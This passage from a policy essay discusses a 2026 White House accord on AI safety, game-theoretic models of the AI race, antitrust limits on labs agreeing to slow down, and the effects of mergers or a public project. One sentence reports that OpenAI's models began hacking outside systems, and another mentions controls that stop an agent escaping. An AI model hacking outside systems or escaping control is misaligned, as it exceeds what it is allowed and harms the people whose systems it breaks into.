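The next joint effort came from the White House. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

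1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which hears from everyone involved in the first three.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

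Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much computing power a lab uses to make its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier still improves its chance of winning the commercial prize and still considers only part of the danger it creates. Passing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change either incentive.

Audits could still persuade labs to do more safety work. But in Gan's model, even if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. If a common rule also limited the labs' speed, the chance would fall to 4%. The comparison depends on Gan's scenario values, but it suggests that safety work combined with a speed limit would reduce the risk much more than safety work alone.

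Gan's model does not include monitoring or oversight, so it may underestimate how much the accord improves safety. A control that stops an agent from escaping makes a lab safer even if the lab develops its next model just as fast. The board committee could also help when managers are in a hurry. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who had heard those warnings themselves might have acted on them. An audit can also delay a release if it finds a serious problem and the board insists on fixing it first.

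However, the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results, so competitors cannot use the audits to check whether the others are keeping their promises. A lasting agreement to hold back would need to let them check this.

### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more for less. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would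 reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July letter as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer argued that leaving AI safety to private agreements could itself be deadly.

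To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the executives had made an agreement. Public support for the same essay is much weaker evidence of one than a schedule or a shared limit on training would be. The harm to subscribers is also uncertain. Gan points out that a common limit on research would free computing power for customers but make them wait longer for better models. He does not claim they would be better off overall.

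Even a lawsuit that fails can discourage cooperation. Felstead notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. Coordination could range from testing each other's models and sharing accident reports to a joint agreement to pause if models cross a danger threshold. An agreement to pause would do the most to slow a race, but it also looks the most like an agreement to restrict output.

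In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they could collude and shut out competitors. Felstead considers two kinds of help: new laws modelled on existing ones for sharing information and joint research, and guidance from regulators.

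Guidance might be enough for shared tests and safety standards. Gan notes that American law already judges some joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. His model supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices. A government rule on speed would avoid most of the legal problem, since the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. But Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, saying strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

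### Fewer rivals, or a public one

Governments could also change who is in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers between firms, or the entry of a cautious public project, can sometimes make society better off. Adding firms made the race more dangerous in both their model and Gan's, so a merger should make it safer.

A public project is harder to judge because it adds a competitor. The simplest model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which no team knows anyone's capability, can show what the project's effect depends on. Suppose a government adds a team that always takes every precaution, μ is 1.5, and a private lab gets nothing if another private lab wins. Solving the model under these assumptions gives the following risks.

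| Teams in the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two private labs | 25% |
| Three private labs | 50% |
| Two private labs and a public project, if the labs get nothing when it wins | 31% |
| Two private labs and a public project, if each lab gets half the value of winning when it wins | 18% |

In the third row, the precautions slow the public project so much that it wins only about 15% of the time. The private labs still fear losing to it, so they lower their safety level from 0.75 to 0.64. The race is safer than it would be with a third private lab, but more dangerous than with no third team. In the last row, the labs have less to fear from losing to the project, so they raise their safety level to 0.78. A public project is therefore more likely to make a race safer if it promises in advance to share what it builds and the labs believe the promise. Replacing a private lab with a public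 project is also safer than adding the project as an extra team.

The promise could fail for ordinary political reasons. A later government might change the project's priorities or close it, and officials who have spent billions of dollars may be as impatient for results as investors are. A national project could also alarm other countries and lead them to start their own.

Mergers have more familiar drawbacks. Customers have less choice and may pay higher prices, and a few executives or officials gain more control over a powerful technology. Mergers can also harm safety. Researchers who resign from a careless lab have fewer places to go, and outsiders have fewer companies to compare it with. A company with no close rival loses fewer customers when its model misbehaves. With fewer labs, one lab's mistake also affects a larger share of the world's AI systems.

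Having fewer competitors does not always make the race safer, even in theory. Armstrong and colleagues found that it made the race more dangerous in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. A merger between two American labs would also leave their competitors in China, so the merged company could still have a reason to hurry.
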